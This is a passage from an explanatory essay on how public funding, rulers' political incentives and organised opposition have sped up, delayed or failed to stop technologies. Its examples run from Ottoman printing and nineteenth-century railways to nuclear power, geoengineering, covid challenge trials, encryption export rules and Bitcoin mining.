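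In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) are more doubtful that the policy did lasting harm. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect on American research. They also classified other countries' policies as flexible or constrained, and in many of the constrained countries the research was illegal.

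| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constrained policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

*Shares of papers published from 1999 to 2010 (from 1998 for RNA interference). A few papers came from countries that the authors did not classify.*

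The American share was at least as high as in the two comparison fields, but the work shifted between states. Publications grew in the states that began funding early and declined in those that never did. California produced 30 percent of the American papers. The states provided $250 million for this research in 2007, while the NIH reported spending $88 million on it in 2008. American scientists also turned to partners abroad, working with those in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with those in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Another researcher interviewed people in China, India and Brazil, some of whom saw American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries.

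The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Vakili and colleagues also found an early lag, but only 42 papers on these cells appeared in the first five years after Thomson's, so a shortfall in those years hardly affects a total of 1,847. Their method could also miss a loss if Americans would otherwise have had an unusually large share of a field they had pioneered. The yearly estimates of Furman and colleagues are better evidence on speed, but the longer count by Vakili and colleagues is better evidence that the country did not fall behind permanently. Together the studies suggest that other funders could replace the federal government, but that this took about three years even for rich universities, and longer for others.

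### The space race and national growth

More patents or papers do not necessarily make a country richer. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) studied how the American space programme affected manufacturing in the long term. Congress created NASA after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and spending rose because of rivalry with Moscow rather than the prospects of particular American factories. According to a summary republished by SUFE, a university in Shanghai, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA documents to identify which counties' industries already specialised in technologies relevant to space. Their study covers 1947 to 1992.

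NASA's contracts increased output, employment and investment in space-related industries, but the programme's wider economic effects were modest. Kantor told Florida State University (2026) that the geopolitical benefits were real but the economic ones were narrower than people often assume. Some workers moved to areas with contracts, but too few to make the national effect differ much from the local one. Relocation was therefore a smaller problem for NASA's contracts than it may have been for the OSRD clusters.

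Other public research may have done more for growth. Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied changes in the research budgets Congress voted for five major agencies, and found that more money for civilian research raised private business productivity in the long run. The goal of the space race was to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union, so its modest economic return is not very surprising.

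These programmes belong to particular periods, and the balance between government and business funding has changed over time. In the 1960s the American government spent about 2 percent of national income on research and development, while business spent about 1 percent. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks*, notes that the shares have since switched. Government funding may be easier to replace when it covers a third of research than when it covers two thirds, at least in fields where firms expect a profit.

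### The dispute over the entrepreneurial state

The economist Mariana Mazzucato made the best-known case for the importance of public funders in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). She argued that governments do much more than correct market failures; they also take early risks that private investors avoid, and sometimes create new markets. Her most famous example is the iPhone, which relies on the internet, satellite positioning and other technologies that American public agencies helped fund.

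In *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi object that when a government pays for an early version of a technology, this does not show that the payment was necessary or that officials foresaw how people would eventually use the technology. The military planners who paid for early computer networks were not trying to make a consumer telephone. McCloskey and Mingardi give most of the credit to entrepreneurs who try things out on customers and lose their own money when they are wrong.

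They are right that a list of publicly funded successes has the same weakness as the battery example. Natural experiments are less prone to it, and their results partly support each side. The NIH estimates are evidence against the idea that public money merely pays for what companies would have done anyway. The OSRD's effect on the direction of American invention also supports Mazzucato, particularly since most of its money went to applied work rather than pure science. But private firms accounted for much of the later growth in the OSRD's clusters, and a company helped pay for Thomson's discovery when the government would not. The OSRD's effect also doesn't establish foresight, because the OSRD was trying to win a war and could have started an electronics boom without anyone there intending to.

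### Less money and no money

None of these experiments removed all of a technology's backers. The NIH study measures the effect of somewhat more or less money near a cut-off, so its result may not apply to a world without the NIH. The average research area in the study received about $41 million and had about 25 related company patents. If every $10 million produced 2.7 patents, removing all the money would remove about 11 of them, or 44 percent. The loss could be larger, because the first grants in a field may matter far more than later ones by training the people everyone else hires. It could also be smaller, because companies and charities might do much more if the NIH disappeared than they do when it rejects a few applications.

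Comparisons also miss any effect that both groups share. If radar research made every American county more inventive, a comparison between counties would not capture that benefit. If British engineers learned from American work, the comparison with Britain would understate the OSRD's effect.

The largest difficulty is that the estimates count patents and papers, while dependence means a delay in a particular technology. A field can lose a third of its papers and still make its main discovery on time, or lose only a few papers that happen to include the main discovery. The estimates are good evidence that funders change how fast a field grows, where people do the work and which fields get ahead, but they cannot show that any one technology would never have existed without a funder's support.

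For a single technology, someone has to estimate when it would otherwise have arrived. MIT did something like this in 1946, when it claimed that five years of work at its radar laboratory had advanced the field by 25 years. Taken literally, this means the radar of 1945 would have arrived in about 1965 without the wartime programme, a dependence of 20 years. But MIT was judging its own laboratory's work and had no comparison group.

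## Why would a ruler or a company block a useful technology?

The American limits on stem cell funding slowed research. Some rulers have gone further and opposed technologies that would have made their countries richer. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Russia built only one railway line in the thirty-year reign of Tsar Nicholas I, whose finance minister complained that trains encouraged useless travel. Both monarchs could have taxed the extra wealth from railways, so it isn't obvious why they opposed them.

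In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that a ruler may block an innovation that makes him more likely to lose power, even if it would also give him more to tax. They call this the political replacement effect.

### The ruler's choice

Their model has a ruler, citizens and a supply of rivals who could replace the ruler. In each period, the ruler first decides whether to adopt a new technology. Chance then determines how costly it would be to replace him. The citizens see this cost and decide whether to keep him. If they remove him, his successor decides whether to adopt the technology, and always does. Whoever holds power at the end of the period collects the taxes. A ruler who has lost power gets nothing from then on.

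The technology is free and multiplies output by α, a number greater than 1. The ruler takes a fixed share of output, so his revenue would grow by the same factor. But adopting the technology may make him easier to remove. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest several reasons. The technology may enrich a rival group, as industry enriched manufacturers and merchants. It may cause unrest in new places, so that the ruler no longer knows where to send his troops. Or he may have risen to power because he suited the old conditions, and he may not suit the new ones.

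Two numbers describe the ruler's position. The first, μ, is his built-in advantage over rivals, so a low μ means strong political competition. The second, γ, is at least 1 and measures how much larger this advantage is if he keeps the old technology. His chances of staying in power are:

with the innovation: ½ + μ

without it: ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

If either formula gives a result below 0 or above 1, the chance is 0 or 1 respectively. The term (α − 1) appears because citizens know a successor would introduce the technology, which gives them a reason to remove a ruler who refuses it. The ruler adopts the technology if α times the first chance is at least as large as the second.

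If μ is zero, the ruler has no advantage to protect, and refusing the technology makes citizens more likely to remove him, so he adopts it. If μ is ½ or more, citizens never remove a ruler who adopts the technology, so he has no reason to block it. Between these values, he blocks it if γ is large enough. Blocking is therefore most likely when political competition is limited but the ruler's power is still threatened.

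A ruler may block a useful technology if it would weaken his power, even though a planner who cared only about output would always adopt it. Those who stand to gain could offer to pay him to allow it, but he would have to trust them to keep paying after he had lost the power to make them.

### A simplified example

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a technology would multiply the revenue a ruler can take by g. He blocks it if his chance of staying in power with the technology, divided by his chance without it, is below 1/g. If the technology would raise revenue by 20 percent, g is 1.2 and the threshold is about 0.83.

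| Ruler | Chance without the innovation | Chance with it | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | Adopts |
| Threatened | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 | Blocks |
| Under strong competition | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.96 | Adopts |
| Threatened, with a foreign rival | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.91 | Adopts |

The threatened ruler would accept a smaller drop in his chance of keeping power in return for 20 percent more revenue, but not a drop from 0.80 to 0.50. The ruler under strong competition is about as likely to lose power whether he blocks the technology or allows it, so he does better to allow it and collect the extra revenue.

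The last row shows why external threats make rulers less likely to block a technology. A country that refuses a technology produces less than it could, which makes it easier to invade, and a successful invader removes the ruler.

The example exaggerates this effect because it assumes that the foreign rival endangers only a ruler who refuses the technology. In Acemoglu and Robinson's own version, the rival may also invade a country that has adopted it, though the invasion is less likely to succeed, so the threat can multiply the ratio by at most g. The threatened ruler's ratio would rise from 0.63 to at most 0.75, and he would still block. A ruler who started at 0.75 could reach 0.90 and would change his mind.

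### Railways, serfs and revolutions

The theory fits several nineteenth-century histories. Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, and the next tsar, Alexander II, began a large railway-building programme and freed the serfs. Japan's rulers had long restricted foreign trade, but turned to rapid industrialisation after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. The Russian elite's earlier fears also proved reasonable. Industry created an urban working class, strikes spread in 1902 and 1903, and a revolution followed in 1905.

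Acemoglu and Robinson add that rulers and landowners are more likely to block change when they have more to lose. In Russia and Austria-Hungary, aristocrats drew large incomes from land worked under nearly feudal conditions, and a new regime could easily have seized that land. British landowners had more varied wealth, and the House of Lords protected their position. These landowners did little to promote the Industrial Revolution but did not resist it, even though it eventually reduced the value of their land. American politicians faced strong competition for votes, and from 1817 federal and state governments subsidised transport heavily.

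These cases are weaker evidence than they may seem, because nobody measured how secure each ruler was before looking at what he did. The Ottoman sultans and the emperors of China look very secure, so the theory would seem to predict that they welcomed industry. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that change might have cost these rulers an unusually large part of their security, or that they were less secure than they looked. The second explanation has some support, since Sultan Selim III tried to reform the army and the taxes that paid for it, and his opponents deposed him in 1807. Still, the theory is hard to refute if its defenders can reclassify a ruler once they know his choice. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves call for separate measures of political competition and of elites' attitudes to technology.

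Defeat in the Crimean War showed that Russia was vulnerable to foreign armies, but it probably also weakened the tsar at home. In the model, either change could have led him to adopt railways, so it is hard to tell which one did.

### Why the Ottomans took up guns before printing

The Ottoman Empire seems to offer a better test, because the same government treated two inventions differently. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) reports that the Ottomans encountered firearms in the 1380s and that their standing infantry, the Janissaries, began using them within a few decades. Yet no sultan officially approved printing in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic script, until nearly three centuries after Gutenberg's press of about 1450.

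Coşgel and colleagues attribute the difference to legitimacy, meaning whatever makes people accept a ruler's right to govern and tax them. In their theory, a ruler fears losing revenue rather than his throne. Soldiers and religious scholars helped the sultan collect taxes, soldiers by force and scholars by persuading Muslims that he was entitled to them. In the sixteenth century, for example, the empire's chief religious authority ruled that a tax called the tithe could lawfully take up to half the crop.

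Guns made soldiers better at conquest and at collecting taxes. Printing threatened the scholars, whose authority came from teaching in person. Students read a text aloud to a teacher, who judged whether they understood it well enough to pass it on. If people could learn from cheap books instead, the scholars would have less authority, and their support would be less useful to the sultan.

A ruler can allow some uses of a technology and block others. In the model, his revenue is proportional to θe^(kθ). θ measures how productively he lets people use the technology, from 1 under a complete ban to a maximum of θ\*. The number k is positive if using the technology strengthens his legitimacy and negative if it weakens it. He allows every use if k is above −1/θ\*, none if k is below −1, and uses up to θ = −1/k in between. If full use would double output (θ\* = 2), he would allow every use at k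 = −0.4, only uses up to θ = 1.25 at k = −0.8, and none at k = −1.2.

The same theory may also explain why printing started faster in Europe. By 1480 more than 110 presses were operating in western Europe. The Church had already lost much of its power to legitimise kings, and universities had ended its control over book production. Coşgel and colleagues think the Ottomans reached a similar point in the early eighteenth century. A few families dominated the top religious posts, corruption had damaged the scholars' reputation, and the sultan relied more on provincial notables. In 1727 he let İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, print in Turkish, but not on religious subjects.

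### Did the sultans ban printing at all?

Many histories say that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, with death as the penalty. Nobody has produced either decree, and Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the first is doubtful. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, argues that the story began as a rumour in early modern Europe and that Ottoman writers adopted it in the nineteenth century.

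The historian Ann Blair, who taught Schwartz, reports that Schwartz could confirm only two of the four decrees that scholars had cited as bans on printing, and that both were permissions (Blair, 2023). One, from 1588, protected European merchants who sold Arabic books in the Ottoman Empire. The other was Müteferrika's licence of 1727. Schwartz traced the story of the ban to André Thevet, a French writer who knew no Arabic and gave no evidence for it in his book of 1584. A century later Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, who had lived among the Janissaries as a prisoner of war and spoke their language, denied that the Turks were forbidden to print.

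Presses had operated in Istanbul since 1493, when two brothers from a family of Jewish refugees from Spain printed a code of religious law there. Titleman, in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, puts the output of the city's Jewish presses at about 800 works in Hebrew characters. Armenians had a press in the 1560s. The capital therefore had the technology, the skills and the sultan's tolerance of printing more than two centuries before Müteferrika.

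This is a serious problem for any claim that the sultans feared the printing press itself, but less of one for Coşgel and colleagues, who argue that the sultans restricted only Arabic script. In their account, Hebrew and Armenian books could not undermine Muslim scholars, and it was easier to police a script than to read every book. Even this narrower rule had exceptions. Athanasios Dabbās printed Christian texts in Arabic in Ottoman Aleppo from 1706 to 1711. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes tax receipts block-printed in Arabic script in the 1690s. The government may have ordered them, or forgers may have made them.

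Some restriction on Turkish printing still seems likely. Müteferrika sought official support for eight years and wrote a treatise on the usefulness of printing to win it. Coşgel and colleagues take the 1727 decree's statement that printing will be "unveiled like a bride" as a sign that the sultan was lifting a restriction. Schwartz thinks Müteferrika included the decree in his first book to promote his press, which would make its language less reliable as evidence of earlier policy. But even without a ban, the risk of refusal could have discouraged printers if they believed they needed permission.

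There are other explanations for the delay besides the sultan's fears. Arabic type was difficult to cast and set. Fine manuscripts had prestige, and cheaper ones could compete with printed books. The French scholar Antoine Galland noticed little market for printed books, although the Ottoman scholar Katib Çelebi complained that he had no way to print maps.

The low output after 1727 also suggests that demand was weak. Müteferrika's press produced only 17 books, and the total for the whole eighteenth century was 33. The rule against printing religious books, which would probably have sold best, lasted until 1802, but it cannot fully explain these numbers. In the decade after the state founded a new press in 1831, six other presses printed 278 books, 218 of them non-religious. That is many times the output of the previous century, although the sultan had allowed non-religious books since 1727.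 Policy may still explain some of the difference, since the eighteenth-century sultans licensed only selected printers.

Religious scholars did not always oppose the press. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that three judges checked Müteferrika's books for accuracy, that senior judges helped to revive his press after his death, and that a high-ranking scholar directed the state press from 1831. Scholars could therefore find a place in the new trade, although this evidence doesn't show what they thought in 1500, when by Coşgel and colleagues' account they had more to lose.

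Ottoman printing is a poor example of a ruler blocking a technology. Printing was long delayed, but the evidence for a general ban is very weak, and the evidence that fear of losing legitimacy caused the delay is indirect. The Ottomans' quick adoption of guns is easier to explain, because a sultan without them would soon have lost wars.

### The Luddites

In Britain the opposition came from workers, and the government protected the machines. From 1811 textile workers in Nottinghamshire, Yorkshire and Lancashire, who called themselves Luddites, broke machinery that they blamed for low wages and lost work. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties.

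The Luddites had a stronger economic reason to oppose the new machines than most landowners did, but they had almost no political power. In the late eighteenth century, only 10 to 15 percent of adult men in Britain could vote. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's view that groups who stand to lose power are a greater obstacle to technology than groups who stand to lose only money. They argue that a group with enough political power could let the technology in and then claim a share of the gains. Weaker groups can seldom block a technology unless a ruler helps them. The scribes of Paris, for example, held back the printing press for only about 20 years.

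British governments had not always favoured industry. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the historian Christopher Hill, who found that officials in the early seventeenth century were hostile to industrial change, or at best indifferent, because they feared unemployment, vagrancy and the rapid enrichment of capitalists. The landed elite became more secure after Parliament became more powerful than the monarchy in 1688, and by 1812 it was willing to defend the machines with troops. The theory would predict this change, but Britain was also at war with Napoleon in 1812 and needed the revenue from industry. Security at home and a threat from abroad both favoured the machines, and this case cannot show which mattered more.

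### When a company fears for its own product

The political replacement effect is named after Arrow's replacement effect, an older idea about companies. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because part of what it earns from a new product replaces its earnings from the old one.

Suppose a company expects to earn $100 million from its existing product. A new product would cost $50 million to develop and earn $130 million, but it would make the old one worthless. A newcomer that developed it would make an $80 million profit. The existing company would make the same profit but lose the $100 million, so it would be $20 million worse off. It would therefore rather not develop the new product, even if its own engineers thought of it first.

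If the company expects somebody else to develop the new product anyway, it will lose the old product's $100 million whatever it does, so it must choose between $80 million and nothing. A likely competitor makes it less attractive for a company to keep things as they are, just as a foreign rival does for a ruler. But competition can also discourage innovation, because a company that expects rivals to copy its new product may not recover the cost of developing it. Acemoglu and Robinson note that economists have found a mixed relationship between competition and innovation among companies, much like the one in their own model.

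Companies are usually less of an obstacle than rulers, for two reasons. First, a newcomer with a better product can sell or license it to the existing company, and a court will enforce the contract, whereas nobody can guarantee payments to a deposed king. Second, a company that declines to develop a product cannot stop others from doing so unless it owns a patent they need, controls an input they cannot replace, or persuades a government to stop them. For example, the Crown gave the Stationers' Company of London a monopoly on printing in England, which the company used to obstruct some kinds of printing, sometimes violently.

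## When does opposition stop a technology?

A ruler or a company that tries to block a technology may succeed at home and change little elsewhere. Tsar Nicholas I kept Russia almost without railways for thirty years while other countries built thousands of miles of track. People who cite a ban as proof that opposition works, or that it doesn't, often don't say whether they mean in one country or worldwide.

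The research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue but did not. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger calls such a case a "resisted technological temptation" if the reason was concern about harm that would not fall directly on the decision-maker. This definition excludes cases where rulers block a technology to protect their own power. Heninger studied nuclear power, solar geoengineering and human challenge trials for vaccines. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists more than ten other candidates that the group has not investigated, including airships, fracking and the genetic engineering of humans.

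### Nuclear power

Rich countries with capable engineers have made opposite choices about nuclear power. After the oil crisis of 1973, the French government announced a huge programme of reactor building without public or parliamentary debate, and nuclear power came to supply about 70 percent of the country's electricity. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed its four plants by 1990. A later Italian government put the cost of that decision at more than €50 billion and planned new reactors, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, a few months after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

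Germany also turned away from nuclear power after Fukushima and closed its last reactors in April 2023. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) cites an estimate by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha of the annual effects of closing the first half of the country's reactors. Generating electricity cost $1.6 billion more, climate damage rose by $1.8 billion, and air pollution caused 1,100 more deaths. The benefits of less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth about $0.2 billion.

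The United States never banned nuclear power. Protesters defeated a planned plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, but the movement could not win nationally, even after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. According to Heninger, safety regulation stopped construction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost 9 times as much. Around the time the last German reactors closed, American companies had completed only two of the reactors begun since 1978. Heninger does not know whether activists deliberately drove up costs or the commission had no reason to care whether anyone built reactors.

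High costs can also perpetuate themselves, because industries usually learn to build things more cheaply by building more of them. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa describes the usual pattern, in which cost falls as a power of the total amount built:

C(x) = C₁x^(−b)

Here x is the total built so far, C₁ is the cost when x is 1, and b measures how fast the industry learns. Suppose that each doubling of the total cuts the cost by 20 percent, so that b is about 0.32. If the total grows eightfold, which is three doublings, the cost falls to 51 percent of its starting level. If opposition limits growth to one doubling, the cost falls only to 80 percent. Reactors then cost 56 percent more than they would have, before builders pay for any new safety rules, and fewer customers want to buy reactors.

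Korzekwa thinks nuclear power followed this curve until about 1970, when regulation and protest interrupted it. They are probably part of the explanation, but construction costs have since risen in most countries with nuclear power, with South Korea the exception. American-style opposition cannot easily explain why costs also rose in countries whose governments strongly supported the industry.

It is also unclear how much money the United States is giving up by not building more nuclear power. AI Impacts starts from a cost of $150 per megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity, about 80 percent of which is construction. If the United States could build reactors at South Korea's price, a quarter of its own, the total would fall to $60. That is cheaper than most coal power ($70 to $160) but not most gas power ($40 to $70). Moving a fifth of the country's electricity from coal to nuclear power would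 save about $16 billion and 20,000 lives a year. Moving the same share from gas would save about 2,000 lives a year but hardly any money, and gas has already replaced much of America's coal.

Restraint of this kind can also weaken. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. In the United States, AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, a campaigning document, claims that the current nuclear revival almost exclusively serves AI companies' demand for power. If that is even partly right, reactors now have a few very rich and eager customers, which they had lacked for decades.

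### Solar geoengineering

Nuclear power was a working industry when its opponents confronted it, but solar geoengineering still consists mostly of proposals. The best-known proposal, which no country has tried, is to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

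Until 2006 climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo, and journals published only one or two papers on it a year. That year Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, published an essay that took it seriously, and by 2009 more than 50 papers a year were appearing. The ideas had been around since the 1970s, so papers before 2006 seem to have been scarce more because scientists feared for their reputations than because of any technical obstacle.

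Outdoor experiments have been much harder to start. AI Impacts counts two attempts between 2010 and 2023 to test the technique in the stratosphere, and neither went ahead. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, the reports of the UN's climate panel do not recommend experiments, and public funding agencies seem to follow their lead. When researchers do find money, environmental groups, often together with indigenous groups, lobby the committees and governments that must approve the test. In 2021, a Harvard team gave up a planned balloon flight in northern Sweden after the Saami Council objected. Local politicians can also stop a test. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports that a city council shut down an experiment with a machine that sprayed a mist of sea salt to reflect sunlight.

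Governments will not use geoengineering until experiments show that the risks are small, but opponents resist the experiments partly because nobody has shown this.

The lack of research is better evidence of the opposition's strength than the lack of deployment. Korzekwa points out that the particles would take effect within months or years and that the damage from warming is not yet very high, so a government could reasonably wait to deploy them even if nobody objected. These reasons for delaying deployment do not explain why governments have funded so little research.

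A taboo among scientists has less influence on people who do not need grants or other scientists' respect. In April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California, hoping that they would burst and begin to cool the planet, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. A few balloons have no measurable effect on the climate, but other companies have larger plans. CleanTechnica (2026), which opposes cooling the planet this way, says that firms such as Stardust face little regulation. If such companies find customers, climate scientists' opposition may matter much less than it has so far.

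### Human challenge trials

In the last stage of testing a vaccine, researchers normally give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see how many in each group catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately infect volunteers, so they need far fewer people and can finish in about two months. Researchers ran at least 60 such trials between 1970 and 2018, for diseases including malaria and cholera. During the covid pandemic, the campaign group 1Day Sooner found 38,000 people in 166 countries willing to take part. Yet a British ethics committee did not approve the first covid challenge trial until 17 February 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. In *First, Do Harm*, Burrell calls the approval exciting but controversial.

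AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) attributes much of the caution to the incentives of American ethics boards. Congress created the boards in 1974 after several scandals, including one in which doctors infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis. A board faces public anger if a trial it approved harms somebody, while the researchers get the credit for any great discovery. Nobody can appeal against a board's refusal, and the board gets no share of a drug company's profits, so it can resist pressure that would sway almost anyone else.

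Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have brought the vaccines forward by two months. Pfizer and Moderna began their final trials in July 2020 and needed four months, while a challenge trial would have needed two. His estimate assumes that researchers could have finished their preparations by July. They would first have had to produce the virus to a medical standard and find a dose that caused only mild illness. He says this usually takes 12 to 18 months and never less than 8. A team that started in March 2020 and took 8 months would have infected its first volunteers in November, just as the ordinary trials were ending. Heninger also considers a faster plan, in which volunteers would have caught the virus directly from patients. He estimates that this might have saved six months, but calls the estimate very speculative.

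Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study estimating that challenge trials could save between one and eight months. *Human challenge trials* (2020), an opinion piece republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, argued that they were unnecessary because the world was recording almost 100,000 new cases a day and ordinary trials would find enough infections. The speed of the Pfizer and Moderna trials supports that argument.

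Heninger spreads the pandemic's estimated costs and deaths in the United States evenly over 25 months. On that basis, saving two months would have avoided $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion in costs and about 100,000 deaths. When he instead compares death rates before and after the vaccines arrived, he gets about 20,000 deaths avoided. Ethical objections probably delayed challenge trials, but it is much less certain that they delayed the vaccines.

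### Who would have gained?

A technology can be worth trillions of dollars to the world but little to anyone able to build it. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. He cannot say whether the value somebody might have captured was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same price as geoengineering or less. The largest oil companies make profits of $10 billion to $25 billion a year, so paying for geoengineering could use up much of that, and they might lose customers who objected to it.

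Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which an electricity company cannot charge for. AI Impacts' own researchers seem to disagree about vaccines. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by selling two months earlier. Korzekwa is not so sure, because demand for the vaccines was not changing that quickly.

There are incentives besides private profit. Health ministries exist to prevent deaths, and governments pay for many things that no company could sell at a profit. But the cases are much better evidence that opposition can stop something that would benefit the public than that it can stop something a powerful actor is determined to have. Technologies that spread despite government opposition are a useful comparison, because the people who spread them usually stood to gain directly.

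### Encryption leaves the United States

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export it, and the government generally approved only weak products, often with keys 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1997 a graduate student found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying possible values on a network of university computers. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to search this way.

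In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. Copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the source code as a book because the export rules did not cover printed books. Anyone abroad could then scan the pages.

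Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish his own encryption program, sued the government in 1995. Four years later, a panel of appeal judges ruled that the export rules violated freedom of speech. The court then withdrew the decision to rehear the case, so it never became a binding precedent, but another appeal court held in 2000 that the constitution protects source code. In January of that year, the government had already allowed companies to export most retail encryption products, with keys of any length, after a technical review.

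Zimmermann had no powerful backer, but American software companies backed the campaign against the export rules. They were losing foreign sales to competitors who could offer strong encryption, and they lobbied hard for the change. The old rules had partly worked. Large companies obeyed them, so for years many people outside the United States used web browsers with weak encryption. The government could delay commercial products this way, but it could not recall a program that anyone could copy for free.

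Similarly, Britain restricted the export of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution and, until 1824, the emigration of skilled workers, but some workers left anyway and rebuilt the machines from memory. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that England did not slow the international spread of its industrial technologies by much.

### Bitcoin mining leaves China

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add transactions to the currency's shared record, and the winner of each round receives new coins. In May 2021 the Chinese government, concerned about financial risk, began to close the industry down. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated China's share of the world's mining at about 75 percent in September 2019 and 46 percent in April 2021. Its estimate fell to zero by July 2021 but was back to 22 percent that September.

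The estimate of zero is almost certainly too low. The Cambridge estimates rely on the internet addresses of miners who belong to certain groups, and Chinese miners could use foreign servers to hide their location. Some of the apparent recovery in September may therefore have been miners who had never stopped. But many did leave, particularly for the United States and Kazakhstan, and the United States became the largest mining country. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China's share was about 14 percent.

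Worldwide, the computing power devoted to mining roughly halved after the ban and recovered by the end of the year. Bitcoin's design makes such a recovery likely. The system pays out a nearly fixed number of coins each day, R, whatever the number of miners. A miner with computing power h, in a network with total power H, can expect to earn

R × h/H

If half the computing power disappears, every remaining miner earns twice as many coins. The Chinese ban therefore raised the earnings of miners everywhere else. This is an extreme case of replaceable participants, because the loss of some made it more profitable for others to step in.

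### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the treaty, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and officially made medicines and vaccines.

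In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were strongly suspicious but had no right to inspect the site, because the treaty has no verification system. They learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

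Unlike Zimmermann's, this programme was expensive and depended completely on a powerful actor. It survived because the actor responsible for enforcing the ban on Soviet territory was also breaking it. Korzekwa cites it as the best example of a government doing something most people consider unethical because it expected to keep its actions secret.

### What separates the cases

The table compares the six cases on features that might explain why opposition succeeded or failed. A chokepoint is an input that few can supply, so whoever controls it can stop everyone else. Official permission works much the same way when nobody can safely proceed without it.

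| Case | Cost of a working version | Chokepoint | Visibility | Governments that must act | Who captures the value | Norms of the scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Held back* | | | | | | |
| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars | Licences and sites | Very high | One, to stop it in one country | Partly the owner, partly the public | Divided |
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 billion a year at full scale | Research grants and permits | High at full scale | All that could afford it | Mostly the whole world | Mostly opposed |
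| Covid challenge trials | Within a drug company's means | Ethics boards and regulators | High, since approval requires published results | The few with leading vaccine makers | Mostly the public, perhaps the company | Cautious |
| *Continued* | | | | | | |
| Strong encryption | A programmer's time | None once published | Low | Nearly all | Users and software companies | Mostly in favour |
| Bitcoin mining | A few thousand dollars | Power supply and special chips | High for large sites, low for small ones | Nearly all | The miner, at once | Little influence |
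| Soviet bioweapons | A large state budget | None outside the state's control | Low, since vaccine work looks similar | One, which was breaking the ban | The Soviet military | Hidden from outsiders by secrecy |

An expensive technology can still be hard to stop, as the Soviet programme shows. A chokepoint helps opponents only if somebody uses it. A handful of companies make nearly all the specialised chips for Bitcoin mining, but when the Chinese government banned mining at home, it did not try to cut off the supply of chips to the rest of the world.

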